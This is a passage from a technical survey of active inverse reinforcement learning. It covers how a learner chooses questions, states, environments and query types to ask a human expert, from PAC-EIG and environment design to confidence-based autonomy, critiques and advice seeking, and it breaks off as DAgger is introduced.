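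Estimating the information in step 4 involves averaging the expert's predicted actions over all samples with the same labels. An 8 by 8 grid with five actions has 256 labels, so few samples will agree on all of them. If no two samples do, the estimate equals the one for Reward-EIG. In the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* version of the paper, Bajgar and colleagues deal with this shortage by counting only the labels of states near the demonstration.

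The table compares the scores for a single question in three situations. In the first two, the robot is south of the mud, plans to go around it, and considers the two penalties equally likely. In the third, it is in the jail cell.

| Score | Penalty 3 or 1 | Penalty 3 or 2.5 | Jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned policy entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action entropy (bits) | 0.99 | 0.83 | 2.32 |
| Expected myopic gain (reward) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
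| ActiveVaR (reward) | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward-EIG (bits) | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0 |
| PAC-EIG (bits) | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

If the possible penalties are 3 and 2.5, the route is already settled, but a researcher who wants to know how much the operator minds mud would still learn a little from the answer. PAC-EIG also avoids the short-sightedness of expected myopic gain. If the robot is 80% sure that the penalty is 3 rather than 1, no single answer can change the route, but PAC-EIG still scores the question at about 0.10 bits.

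### Testing the objection to policy entropy

Bajgar and colleagues give a two-state example in which the entropy rule selects a state where the better action is already known. In this settled state, one action scores 1 and the other scores 5 or 7 with equal probability. In the open state, each of the two actions independently scores 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.9. With β = 2, they calculate an entropy of 1.0 bit for the settled state and 0.860 for the open one, so the rule would choose the settled state.

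These figures count any two different action probabilities as separate outcomes, but the rule that Lopes and colleagues proposed sorts the probabilities into bins. In the settled state, the expert picks the better action with probability 0.9997 or 0.99999. With ten bins, the number Bajgar and colleagues used in their experiments, both values fall in the top bin and the score is 0. The open state still scores 0.860, so the rule selects the right state to query. Separating the two probabilities in the settled state would take almost 3,000 bins.

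The objection does hold with other numbers. If the better action is ahead by either 0.3 or 1.0, the expert picks it with probability 0.65 or 0.88, respectively. These probabilities fall in different bins, so the settled state scores 1 bit and the rule selects it for an unnecessary query. The rule is therefore most likely to waste queries on settled decisions with modest differences in value, because the expert's choice is nearly certain when the differences are large.

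### Why PAC-EIG cannot get stuck

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG eventually reaches the PAC target if the learner asks about single states. The proof has three steps.

They first show that if a policy's regret is at least ε, its action must have an immediate regret of at least (1 − γ)ε in at least one state, because smaller losses could not add up to ε. If no policy meets the target, the learner's policy has a regret of at least ε with probability greater than δ. The state with the large immediate regret may differ from one reward to another, but there are only |S| states, so at least one of them must have an immediate regret that large with probability δ/|S| or more.

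Second, they show that asking in that state is informative. The learner uses the action most likely to be best, so with |A| actions it is right with probability at least 1/|A|. If it is right, the expert chooses it at least as often as any alternative. If it is wrong by (1 − γ)ε or more, the expert chooses some better action at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often. The expert's answer therefore helps to distinguish the two cases, and the expected information is at least

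δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|).

Third, they use the fact that uncertainty is finite. The labels start with a limited amount of entropy, and every question asked before the target is met removes at least this much on average. Dividing the starting entropy by the minimum gain bounds the expected number of questions:

4 log(3) |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

For a grid with 64 states and 4 actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 2.4 trillion questions. The proof in the journal version has different constants and gives between 150 and 240 billion. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. The bound guarantees that the learner won't ask about the jail cell forever, but it is useless for predicting how many questions a real task will need.

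Part of the bound's size reflects real difficulty, however. With these settings, the learner may have to detect an immediate regret of 0.01, and an expert with β = 2 chooses the better of two actions that differ by this much only 50.5% of the time. The learner would need roughly 16,000 answers about that one state to identify the better action with a 10% chance of error. The rest of the bound comes from worst-case assumptions, such as that every question yields only the minimum information.

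Bajgar and colleagues describe their 2025 guarantee as the first for active IRL with noisy demonstrations, although Melo and Lopes' earlier bound also allows for errors, but only for picking the correct reward from a finite list. The 2025 theorem bounds the policy's regret and allows any prior and ties between actions. It assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and the probability it guarantees is only as trustworthy as the learner's prior.

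### Results in gridworlds

The experiments used three kinds of grid, each with 16 random seeds and up to 150 questions. The simulated experts followed the Boltzmann-rational formula exactly, and the learner was given their β.

In the 6 by 6 grid with the jail cell, the goal's reward of 100 was given, and the learner had to infer the penalties for mud, water and lava. Each query returned a whole demonstration. Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG both produced an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations on all 16 seeds, while summed action entropy selected the jail cell for every query.

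The 10 by 10 grid had a random reward in every cell but only two possible starting cells, and the learner asked for single actions. A weighted form of PAC-EIG did much better than the other methods and reached zero true regret by question 50. It multiplies each state's immediate regret by how often the learner's policy is expected to visit that state, with later visits discounted. Plain PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, so the advantage came from the weighting. The unweighted score includes mistakes in cells that the policy never visits from either starting point, even though they cannot add to its regret. ActiveVaR was about as good as Reward-EIG at learning the reward, which confirms that learning the reward and reducing regret can require different questions.

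The 8 by 8 grid also had random rewards, but episodes could start anywhere and the expert was noisier, with a β of 2 instead of 4. Reward-EIG and the methods based on regret did about equally well on both goals. They beat every earlier method except ActiveVaR, which roughly matched them. If every cell can be a starting point, the policy has to be good everywhere, so learning the rewards and learning to act require much the same information. Action entropy improved little after about 50 questions because the learner kept returning to cells where several actions were almost equally good.

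Choosing the question added almost nothing to the computing time. Drawing rewards from the posterior took between 5 seconds and about 5 minutes per question, depending on the grid. The grids were small, though, and the learner knew where every action led.

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compared whole demonstrations with single actions by how much information each gave about the reward. A demonstration contained 8.8 actions on average and taught the learner more than one answer about a single state. Per action, however, single-state questions, which give the learner more control, did better. In the grid with the jail cell, a single action was almost as good as a whole demonstration because nearly all the information was in a few cells.

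Cui and Niekum note in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018) that people are not used to choosing the best action in a single state without context. If a person takes as long to understand one isolated state as to drive nine moves, asking for the whole demonstration is better. The simulated experts were equally reliable when answering about single states and when giving whole demonstrations, so the experiments cannot show how much the lack of context matters with real people.

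## Choosing the environment in which the expert demonstrates

The methods so far keep the environment fixed and choose where the expert acts within it. A learner can instead change the environment, for example by moving obstacles or altering the friction of the floor, and ask the expert to do the same task again. The aim is to learn a transferable reward, one that still produces good policies after a change in the dynamics, the rules that determine where each action leads.

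Villin and colleagues present what they believe is the first active IRL algorithm that chooses the environment's dynamics and has a guarantee on the number of demonstrations it needs. They note that it is easy to change an object's mass in a robotics lab or the road conditions in a driving simulator, whereas every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

### What one environment cannot reveal

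The delivery robot's operator goes around the mud 78% of the time. In the earlier example of potential shaping, two rewards fit this behaviour equally well:

- **Splash reward:** driving into the mud costs 3, and moves made from the mud cost nothing.
- **Wear reward:** driving into the mud costs 1.2, and every attempted move from the mud costs 2.

If e is the penalty for entering and w is the penalty for each attempted move, which comes one move later, the operator's behaviour shows only that e + 0.9w = 3.

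Now suppose it rains, and each attempt to leave the mud fails half the time. The robot makes more attempts, so w matters more, and the total penalty becomes e + 1.64w. Driving straight is worth 5.18 under the splash reward and 3.71 under the wear reward, so the operator would go around 89% of the time under the splash reward and 97% under the wear reward. If the robot observes 89%, it can solve the two equations to get e = 3 and w = 0.

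A second environment can help only if it changes how the unknown costs add up. If a fallen tree lengthens the dry route but the mud stays the same, the new environment doesn't help, because driving straight is still worth 6 under both rewards and the operator's choice again depends only on e + 0.9w.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two general conditions for when a learned reward transfers to new dynamics. If the learner observes experts under at least two sufficiently different dynamics, the reward it learns can transfer to any dynamics. If it observes an expert under only one, they can guarantee transfer only to small changes in those dynamics. Even with many environments, the learner cannot detect a constant added to every reward, but this is harmless over a fixed number of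 moves because the constant changes the value of all policies equally.

### Picking the environment with the largest expected loss

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by the loss that uncertainty about the reward could cause. For each environment T, the learner finds the policy with the smallest average loss over the candidate rewards. It then asks for a demonstration where even this policy loses most:

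max over T, min over π, of E[V*(R, T) − V^π(R, T)].

Suppose the robot considers the splash and wear rewards equally likely. On the rainy map, going around is better under both, so the robot would lose nothing and the score is 0. If the detour took eight moves instead of four, going around would be worth only 4.78. Driving straight would then be better under the splash reward, but going around would still be better under the wear reward. The best compromise is to go around, which loses 0.40 under the splash reward and nothing under the wear reward, so the score is the average, 0.20. The robot therefore asks for a demonstration on the rainy map with the longer detour.

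The first test used a maze with three goals and some lava, in which the learner could move the walls. An expert in a fixed maze always heads for the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations never reveal the other two. The learner found all three goals from two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, while randomly generated mazes did not reveal them all.

For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a separate reward to the demonstrations from each environment and use these estimates as the candidate rewards. They tested this version on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, with 50 demonstrations per task. The table shows scores in environments where the expert had never acted, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

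| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Choosing environments worked better than drawing them at random on two of the four tasks. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, having several environments helped, but how they were chosen made no clear difference. On Swimmer, behaviour cloning scored 130, well above every method that learned a reward, because the changes in gravity and body shape hardly affected the cloned policy.

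### Measuring what an environment can teach

Villin and colleagues choose environments by the information they provide about the reward. Their method relies on three main assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, with the same unknown weights θ in every environment.
- The expert follows the variant of the Boltzmann-rational model in which the expert also values keeping choices random. The learner knows β.
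- There is a finite list of environments, and the learner knows the dynamics of each.

In each of n rounds, the learner picks an environment from the list and observes m demonstrations there. It then looks for weights under which the optimal policy meets each feature as often, on average, as the expert did. The goal is a small transfer error, the value lost by acting on the learned reward in the listed environment where that reward works worst.

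To measure information, they use the curvature of the optimal value V*(θ) as a function of the weights. Its slope gives how often the expert is expected to meet each feature, and its curvature gives how fast those frequencies change with the weights. If a small change in the weights would alter the expert's behaviour a lot, a few demonstrations are enough to detect it. If the curvature is zero in some direction, no number of demonstrations will reveal a change in that direction. On the dry map, the curvature is zero in the direction where e falls by 0.9 for each unit added to w.

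The information gain of an environment P compares what it offers with what the learner already has:

gain(P) = max over directions v of (information from P along v) / (information collected so far along v).

The learner picks the environment with the largest gain. Suppose the robot's list has ten dry maps that all provide the same information about e + 0.9w, and one rainy map. Cycling through the list for 110 rounds would give the rainy map only 10 demonstrations. If the robot instead picks by gain, each dry map's gain is one divided by the total number of demonstrations on dry maps, and the rainy map's gain is one divided by its own number. The robot therefore splits its requests equally between dry and rainy conditions, which gives the rainy map 55 demonstrations.

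### The warm-up and the guarantee

The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. If its estimate of them is far off, it may misjudge which environments are informative. The algorithm therefore starts with a round-robin warm-up, using each environment in turn. It switches to the gain rule once it has enough information in every direction that the listed environments can reveal.

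After the warm-up, the transfer error in each environment is at most its information gain multiplied by a factor common to all environments. The gain rule thus asks for a demonstration where this limit is highest. Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the transfer error after n rounds is at most of order

d* × d_U / (n × m),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the listed environments can reveal, and d* is a related quantity that also accounts for randomness in the dynamics. The result requires that the warm-up take up no more than half the rounds and that m not be too large. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. For round-robin selection throughout, their analysis guarantees only an error that grows with the length of the list.

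The value lost by acting on the estimated reward weights falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, because the loss grows with the square of the error in the weights and that error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Ten times as many demonstrations should therefore cut the loss to about a tenth.

In an environment outside the list, any directions that the listed environments cannot reveal add further error. If the list had only dry maps, the robot would never learn how to behave in the rain, even with more demonstrations.

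The guarantee is hard to use because the warm-up requires an amount of information that grows with the fourth power of the horizon. With the experiments' settings, β = 20 and a horizon of 100, the warm-up would take more than ten million demonstrations, but the experiments used 100. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is conservative and instead set the warm-up to a third of the budget.

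The guarantee also extends to an expert whose β differs from the assumed value. The extra error grows with the square of the mismatch, but the proof covers only small mismatches. With the same settings and weights of length 1, the assumed β could be wrong by only about five parts in a million. The theorem doesn't apply to larger mismatches, though the algorithm may still work.

### Where the fivefold saving comes from

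The experiments used simulated experts who followed the assumed model exactly. The learner saw one demonstration per round, and the results are averages over 20 runs. In the first set of experiments, every list had ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and five actions.

When all ten environments revealed the same things about the reward, it made no difference which one the expert demonstrated in. When they differed from one another to a similar degree, the gain rule chose each about equally often, much like round-robin. The rule helped most when the differences were uneven, because it then concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to most of the others, and on the one least like the rest.

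The next table shows the largest loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

| Method | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Gain rule from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then gain rule | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
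| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

A reward learned in a single environment did worse than a cloned policy in both columns. In these tests, inferring a reward did better than cloning the policy only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

The figure of "up to five times fewer demonstrations" comes from a second experiment, with 100 small mazes. It applies to the gain rule without a warm-up, a version the theorem doesn't cover. This version needed 20 demonstrations to reach the transfer error that round-robin reached with 100, one per maze. The version with a warm-up caught up with the version without one after about 60 demonstrations.

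The theorem doesn't explain the saving either. Its bound is better than round-robin's only if the list has more environments than there are directions to learn. Cao and colleagues' count implies that a single open maze with 49 cells and five actions already reveals about 49 × 4 = 196 directions, and there were only 100 mazes. More likely, many of the mazes were redundant, so round-robin kept requesting demonstrations that added little.

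About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and the gain rule often chose these. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes give the learner no information. But in the later paper, the simulated expert moves at random when it cannot reach a goal, which reveals that all the reachable cells have the same reward. A person might instead stop, or keep trying the blocked route. The learner would misread this behaviour, so this part of the result may not carry over to human experts.

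The learner can also choose all the environments in advance, which is useful if the expert is available only once. This worked fairly well on the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than round-robin.

### How many samples active IRL needs

Earlier theoretical work studied how much data a learner needs to recover a reward in a single environment. The results are hard to compare because they measure different things. The bounds for GBS-IRL and PAC-EIG are on the number of answers from an expert in an environment the learner already knows, whereas most of the work below is about learning the environment.

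Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner already knows the expert's optimal policy but has to estimate the dynamics from observed moves, none of which involves questioning the expert. They construct a family of problems with nearly identical dynamics, each of which requires a different reward. For S states, the learner needs on the order of S log S observed moves to tell these problems apart. With 100 states, a learner that has seen fewer than about 46 moves will choose wrongly at least half the time.

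*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that estimates both the dynamics and the expert's policy. The learner can query a simulator at any state and action, and each query returns the next state and the expert's action. The paper analyses the full set of rewards that fit the expert and how errors in estimating this set affect a policy in another environment.

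Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then prove both a lower and an upper bound for estimating that set. With A actions, accuracy ε and failure probability δ, the number of queries is of order

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²,

or H² instead of H³ if the dynamics stay the same throughout an episode. For a grid with 100 cells, four moves, a horizon of 12 and an accuracy of 0.1, the lower bound is about 240,000 queries in the worst case. Their main result takes the expert's policy as known, so these queries again serve to learn the dynamics.

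The upper bound comes from a learner that queries every state and action equally often, so in the worst case, choosing queries actively can improve on uniform sampling by at most constant and logarithmic factors. Active selection can still help on easier problems, where some states matter much more than others.

AceIRL is the algorithm by Lindner and colleagues that must reach a state before querying the expert there. At every state it visits, it observes the expert's action and the result of its own action. A simple version goes to the most uncertain states, while the full version predicts how much each possible route would reduce the uncertainty and considers only policies that could still be optimal. Both need at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples, and the full version has a smaller bound when the best action is clearly better than the others.

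| Work | What it counts | What it assumes about the expert | Order of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio | Observed moves | Optimal, policy known | At least S log S |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Simulator queries | Optimal, policy estimated | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Simulator queries | Optimal, policy known | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² |
| Lindner and colleagues | Moves, each with an expert action | Optimal, policy estimated | H⁵SA/ε² |
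| Villin and colleagues | Whole demonstrations | Partly random, β known | d* × d_U/ε |

The bound for AceIRL lacks the extra factor of S in the 2023 result because AceIRL has an easier target. Metelli and colleagues explain that the earlier papers compare chosen reference rewards, whereas theirs requires every reward in the true set to have a close match in the estimated set, and vice versa. The bound in the last row grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but Villin and colleagues assume the dynamics are known and count a demonstration of 100 moves as one sample.

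Having to travel to states doesn't change the worst-case rate, but it did increase the number of samples needed in the experiments with AceIRL. In an environment with four paths, one of which led to a reward, the full version needed about 10,800 samples to reach a fixed level of regret. Random exploration needed 17,800 and the simple version 24,200, while uniform sampling with a simulator needed only 1,900. The full version updated its route every 50 episodes. When it updated only every 200, it needed 16,200 samples and lost most of its advantage over random exploration.

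These environments were all small. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) observe in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no existing algorithm for estimating the full set of rewards can handle large state spaces. Villin and colleagues restrict their study to environments small enough to solve exactly, and suggest learning the features with a neural network to handle larger ones.

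## Robots that decide when to ask and what kind of question to put

In the methods described so far, the learner mostly picks its questions from a list of possible states, starting points or environments. A robot at work meets one state at a time and has to decide there whether to act or ask. It can also ask for something other than an action, such as whether a movement it just performed was right or which details of a task matter.

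### Acting or asking at each step

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, train a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state and gives a confidence for each prediction. The learner doesn't infer a reward or need to know where actions lead. Whenever it finishes an action, it applies two tests to the new state and acts alone only if the state passes both:

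- **Distance:** the most similar state in the training data is closer than a threshold.
- **Confidence:** the classifier's confidence in its prediction is above a threshold.

The confidence test detects ambiguous states, where the expert has demonstrated different actions in states that look alike. It can miss unfamiliar states, which the distance test detects. If the demonstrated states form a ring, for instance, many classifiers assign their highest confidence to the middle, where they have no data. ThriftyDAgger, a later method, combines a test for new states with an estimate of risk.

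If the state fails either test, the robot stops and asks for an action. While it waits, it keeps checking its surroundings, and it carries on without an answer if the state changes to one that passes both tests. If it gets an answer, it adds it to its training data, retrains the classifier and updates the thresholds. The method only suits tasks in which the robot can safely pause to wait.

The distance threshold is three times the average distance between a training state and its nearest neighbour. The learner sets the confidence threshold by classifying data held back from training and averaging the confidence of its wrong predictions. It sets a separate threshold for each of the classifier's decision boundaries, because a single threshold can be too strict in one region and too lax in another. Suppose the classifier wrongly predicts "straight" for three held-back states, with confidences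 of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The threshold for "straight" is then 0.6, and the robot will act alone at 0.65 even though it made a mistake at 0.7. Chernova and Veloso use the average to avoid overfitting to noisy data, and note that the maximum would be more cautious.

The robot can be confident in a wrong action, so the expert also watches it and may correct it without being asked. The robot applies the correction to the state in which it chose the action, which may be earlier than when the expert noticed the problem. For example, if a car gets too close to the one in front, the expert can indicate that it should have changed lanes. Chernova and Veloso call this combination of requests and corrections Confidence-Based Autonomy.

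### Five ways to choose demonstrations on a highway

They tested it on a simulated car that drives at 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph. The car cannot brake, so at each step it either stays in its lane or moves one lane left or right. The learner knows its lane and has noisy measurements of the distance to the nearest car in each of the three traffic lanes. One author acted as the expert and trained the car in five ways. All five began with the same 300 actions, recorded in about a minute of driving.

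| Who chose the demonstrations | Actions demonstrated | Final time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner, automatic thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Expert, as corrections only | 547 | 0% |
| Learner's requests and expert's corrections | 703 | 0% |

In addition to the 300 shared actions, the expert chose 1,000 in advance, while the learner with automatic thresholds asked for only 204 and had fewer collisions. The expert had to guess which examples would help, without seeing where the classifier was uncertain. But requests alone never eliminated the collisions, and the learner also needed corrections. Most of the collisions happened when the car merged too close to another and touched its bumper.

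Corrections alone required 156 fewer demonstrated actions than the full method, partly because the full method's learner often asked about states where it would have acted correctly anyway. However, with corrections alone the car collided 278 times during training instead of 188. The expert also had to watch constantly, with the simulator slowed from five frames per second to two. Corrections alone may be the better choice if mistakes during training do little harm, but with a real car the extra questions are clearly worth asking.

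Chernova and Veloso attribute 83% of the full method's demonstrations to the learner's requests. That share must include the 300 recorded actions, because otherwise the expert would have made only 69 corrections in total, fewer than the 73 among the last 100 demonstrations. Excluding the recorded actions, the learner requested about 280 demonstrations and the expert volunteered about 120 corrections, mostly towards the end.

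These counts are only a rough guide to the savings. They come from one expert who knew the algorithm, and the training runs had different stopping rules, such as ending when the learner stopped asking or when the expert saw no further improvement.

### Asking forever or stopping too soon

When a robot meets an obstacle in open space, going left and going right may be equally good, and people tend to pick one arbitrarily. Their answers then conflict, so the classifier's confidence stays low and the robot keeps asking. Summed action entropy had the same problem in the jail cell. Chernova and Veloso addressed this in other work by letting the policy represent a choice between several acceptable actions.

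The method can also stop asking too soon. In *Active Imitation Learning*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) tried it on cart-pole, where the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The learner improved quickly but became confident too early and never reached the expert's level. On their version of the driving task, the method did worse than asking about random states.

Judah and colleagues started every learner with as little data as possible, and found that Confidence-Based Autonomy improved when it started with more. The threshold rule may explain this. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-back data, the threshold is 0 and the confidence test always passes, so it never prompts a question. With only ten held-back states, a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time has a 35% chance of making no mistakes. Judah and colleagues mention only the confidence test when they describe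 the method, and the distance test might have prompted more questions.

Their own method, RAIL-DA, has no threshold. It is a form of imitation query-by-committee, the approach that Melo and Lopes compared with GBS-IRL. The learner repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in a simulator to collect states.
2. Let a committee of policies, all consistent with roughly the same answers, vote on the action in each state.
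3. Ask the expert about one state, favouring those where the committee disagrees and those that are common in the sample.
4. Add the answer to the data and retrain.

Suppose a committee of five splits 3–2 in a state that makes up 1% of the sample, and 4–1 in a state that makes up 10%. The entropy of the votes is 0.97 bits in the rare state and 0.72 in the common one. If the learner multiplies entropy by frequency, it asks about the common state, which scores about seven times as high.

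On cart-pole, RAIL-DA matched the expert after 30 to 35 questions, while a learner that asked at every step from the start of a run needed about 100 to come close. Weighting states by frequency mattered most when many states were useless. In a bicycle-balancing task, two methods that treated every state as equally likely asked almost all their questions about bicycles that had already fallen or could not be saved.

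### When the expert can reject the question

No action can save a bicycle that is certain to fall, so any action the expert names in that state is arbitrary. In a 2014 paper, Judah and colleagues suggest letting the expert call such a query "bad" instead of naming an action, but their experiments did not include these answers. Three of them had already used such answers in a 2011 workshop paper, as part of a Bayesian method for choosing later questions, but not for learning the policy.

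Labeling a state "bad" can provide information that an action label leaves out. If the delivery robot is in the shallow water and asks which way to go, the answer "north" gives it a way out, while "you should never be there" shows that an earlier move was wrong and that similar states are not worth asking about. But the second answer doesn't help the robot get out, so a robot that might slip in by accident still needs an action.

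### Label, demonstration and feature queries

People can also ignore a robot's question, especially if they think it is a bad one. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz had 24 people teach a robot that asked at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when invited. They learned from their early work that people do not enjoy a constant stream of questions. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) then studied what kind of question a robot should ask.

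They point out that a plain action label is impractical for many physical skills, because a person cannot easily name the motor commands for a single position of an arm. They compare three alternatives:

- **Label query:** the robot performs a whole movement and asks whether it was correct, as in "Can I pour cereal like this?" The label here is a yes or no, not the name of an action.
- **Demonstration query:** the robot sets up a starting position and asks the person to take over, as in "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" This is a trajectory query.
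- **Feature query:** the robot asks about one aspect of the task in general, as in "Can I pour at different heights?"

A label query can reveal that a movement is acceptable even though nobody would have demonstrated it. One of the robot's cereal-pouring movements was valid but unlike any that the participants showed it, probably because they found it awkward to guide the arm that way. A feature query gives the robot a rule that covers many states. Demonstrations alone don't show whether a person always holds the bottle at the same height out of habit or because the height matters.

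### What people ask and what they find easy to answer

In the first of two experiments, 12 people learned four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to represent a sandwich. For each task, they watched videos of two demonstrations, asked the experimenter at least three questions and then performed the task in new arrangements. Each person asked roughly 41 questions over the four tasks. On average, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries.

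Most of the questions (81%) called for a yes or no, and 62% involved a physical action or gesture, such as tilting a block while asking whether the angle mattered. Actions and gestures were more common for movements (74%) than for goals (46%), presumably because movements are harder to describe in words. The share of demonstration queries may have been low partly because participants could replay the videos whenever they liked.

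In the second experiment, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, a humanoid robot. They guided its arm through two demonstrations of each skill, then answered two scripted questions. The last three columns of the table show how many people ranked each type of question first.

| Question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Smartest | Easiest | Most informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 | 4 |
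| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 | 6 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant. Label queries ranked easiest, but with 18 people the difference could be chance. Opinions on informativeness were split, and eight people ranked demonstration queries least informative. Asking and answering together took about 17 seconds for a label or feature query and about 31 seconds for a demonstration query.

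Feature queries caused the most confusion. Four people needed the experimenter to repeat the first one, and one of them also needed help with the second. Yes-or-no answers also left out important conditions. One participant said yes to a way of pouring cereal, then explained in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore recommend that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes". They favour feature queries overall but acknowledge they are the hardest to generate automatically in a form that people understand.

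The experiment has two larger limitations. It always paired each type of question with the same skill, so a preference for feature queries could partly reflect a preference for the questions about pouring soda. Simon's questions were scripted and no learning algorithm used the answers, so the results show how people reacted to the questions but not which type would teach a robot fastest. They also provide little evidence about robots that can phrase their own questions or discuss an unclear answer.

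### Marking the good and bad parts of a route

If a person answers "no" to a label query, the answer doesn't show which part of the movement was wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot perform the skill in short pieces and ask after each one. In Cui and Niekum's method, the learner instead shows a complete trajectory, and the expert divides it by marking where it changes from good to bad or back again. In their grid experiments, labeling all eight moves of a trajectory took two such marks on average.

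The learner generates each trajectory from the best policy for one sampled reward, so the trajectory follows a consistent aim and should be easier for a person to judge than a mixture of individually informative moves. The learner then predicts the person's verdicts, estimates how much they would change its probabilities for the rewards, and shows the trajectory with the largest expected change. This takes a lot of computation because the learner has to resample the rewards for both possible verdicts on every move it considers.

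The learner takes the Boltzmann-rational probability of the proposed action as the likelihood of a "good" verdict, and one minus that probability as the likelihood of "bad". If the delivery robot proposes driving through the mud and the operator marks this as bad, the robot learns as much as if the operator had gone around, because with only two routes, rejecting one is the same as choosing the other. With four possible moves, only one of them best and each equally likely to be it, a verdict on a single move gives 0.81 bits on average, while naming the best move gives 2 bits.

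In a critique, however, the expert can approve several actions in the same state, whereas a demonstrated action shows only one that the expert would take. The probability rule doesn't fully account for this advantage. If four moves are equally good, it gives each only a 25% chance of approval, although an expert following Cui and Niekum's instructions would approve all four.

Cui and Niekum compared their method with Lopes and colleagues' entropy rule on 100 grids with 48 features. When the entropy rule could ask for eight actions for every trajectory the critic judged, it was ahead at first, but the gap had nearly closed after 12 rounds. Critiques did better for the same labelling effort, but this measure counts placing a mark as equal to choosing an action and ignores the effort of watching the trajectory. Simon's label queries took about four times as long to perform as to answer, so the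 real saving could be much smaller. Cui and Niekum used a simulated expert and left a study with people for later.

### Asking for advice that covers many states

In *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016), the learner asks the expert about a group of states at once. The expert lists actions to prefer and actions to avoid, and may leave others out. For example, a student driver could ask what to do at any yellow light. The expert might prefer braking and advise against accelerating, but leave out steering because the driver may be about to turn. A single action label would cover only one yellow light and would not show which other actions are forbidden and which are acceptable.

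The learner starts with recorded demonstrations and groups the states in which the demonstrator behaved similarly. It scores each state by

U(s) = w F(s) + (1 − w) G(s),

where F is the entropy of the demonstrated actions, G is the entropy of the learned policy's actions, and w sets the balance between them. It then asks about the group with the highest average score. When it next infers a reward, it looks for one under which the worst preferred action in each state is still worth more than the best action to avoid.

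The aim is to correct a demonstrator who makes the same mistake in many places, such as rolling through stop signs. But if the demonstrator makes that mistake every time, F is low, so the learner may ask about it late or not at all, unless the learned policy is uncertain there for another reason.

In simulated navigation, sailing and traffic-light tasks, advice about groups of states improved the policy faster than advice about single states. The expert's advice was always correct for most states in a group, but not necessarily for all of them. In the navigation task, 94% of states were in a group where most states shared their best action, compared with 70% in the traffic task. Performance dropped when Odom and Natarajan deliberately made the groups worse. A human expert would also find it harder to give advice about groups, because the algorithm groups states by the demonstrator's actions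 and a group may not have a simple description like "any yellow light".

Advice still concerns actions, so it cannot distinguish the splash reward from the wear reward on the dry map. Melo and Lopes also show how to combine answers about actions with direct information about the reward. If the operator can give a number for the penalty for attempting a move from the mud, that single answer identifies the right reward, since the penalty is 0 under the splash reward and 2 under the wear reward.

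## DAgger: labelling the states the learner's own policy reaches

In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner follows its own policy, and the expert gives the right action for every state it reaches. Unlike the robots in the previous section, the learner does not choose which states to ask about. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the method as a remedy for covariate shift. The learner copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward.

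### How one early mistake can ruin a run

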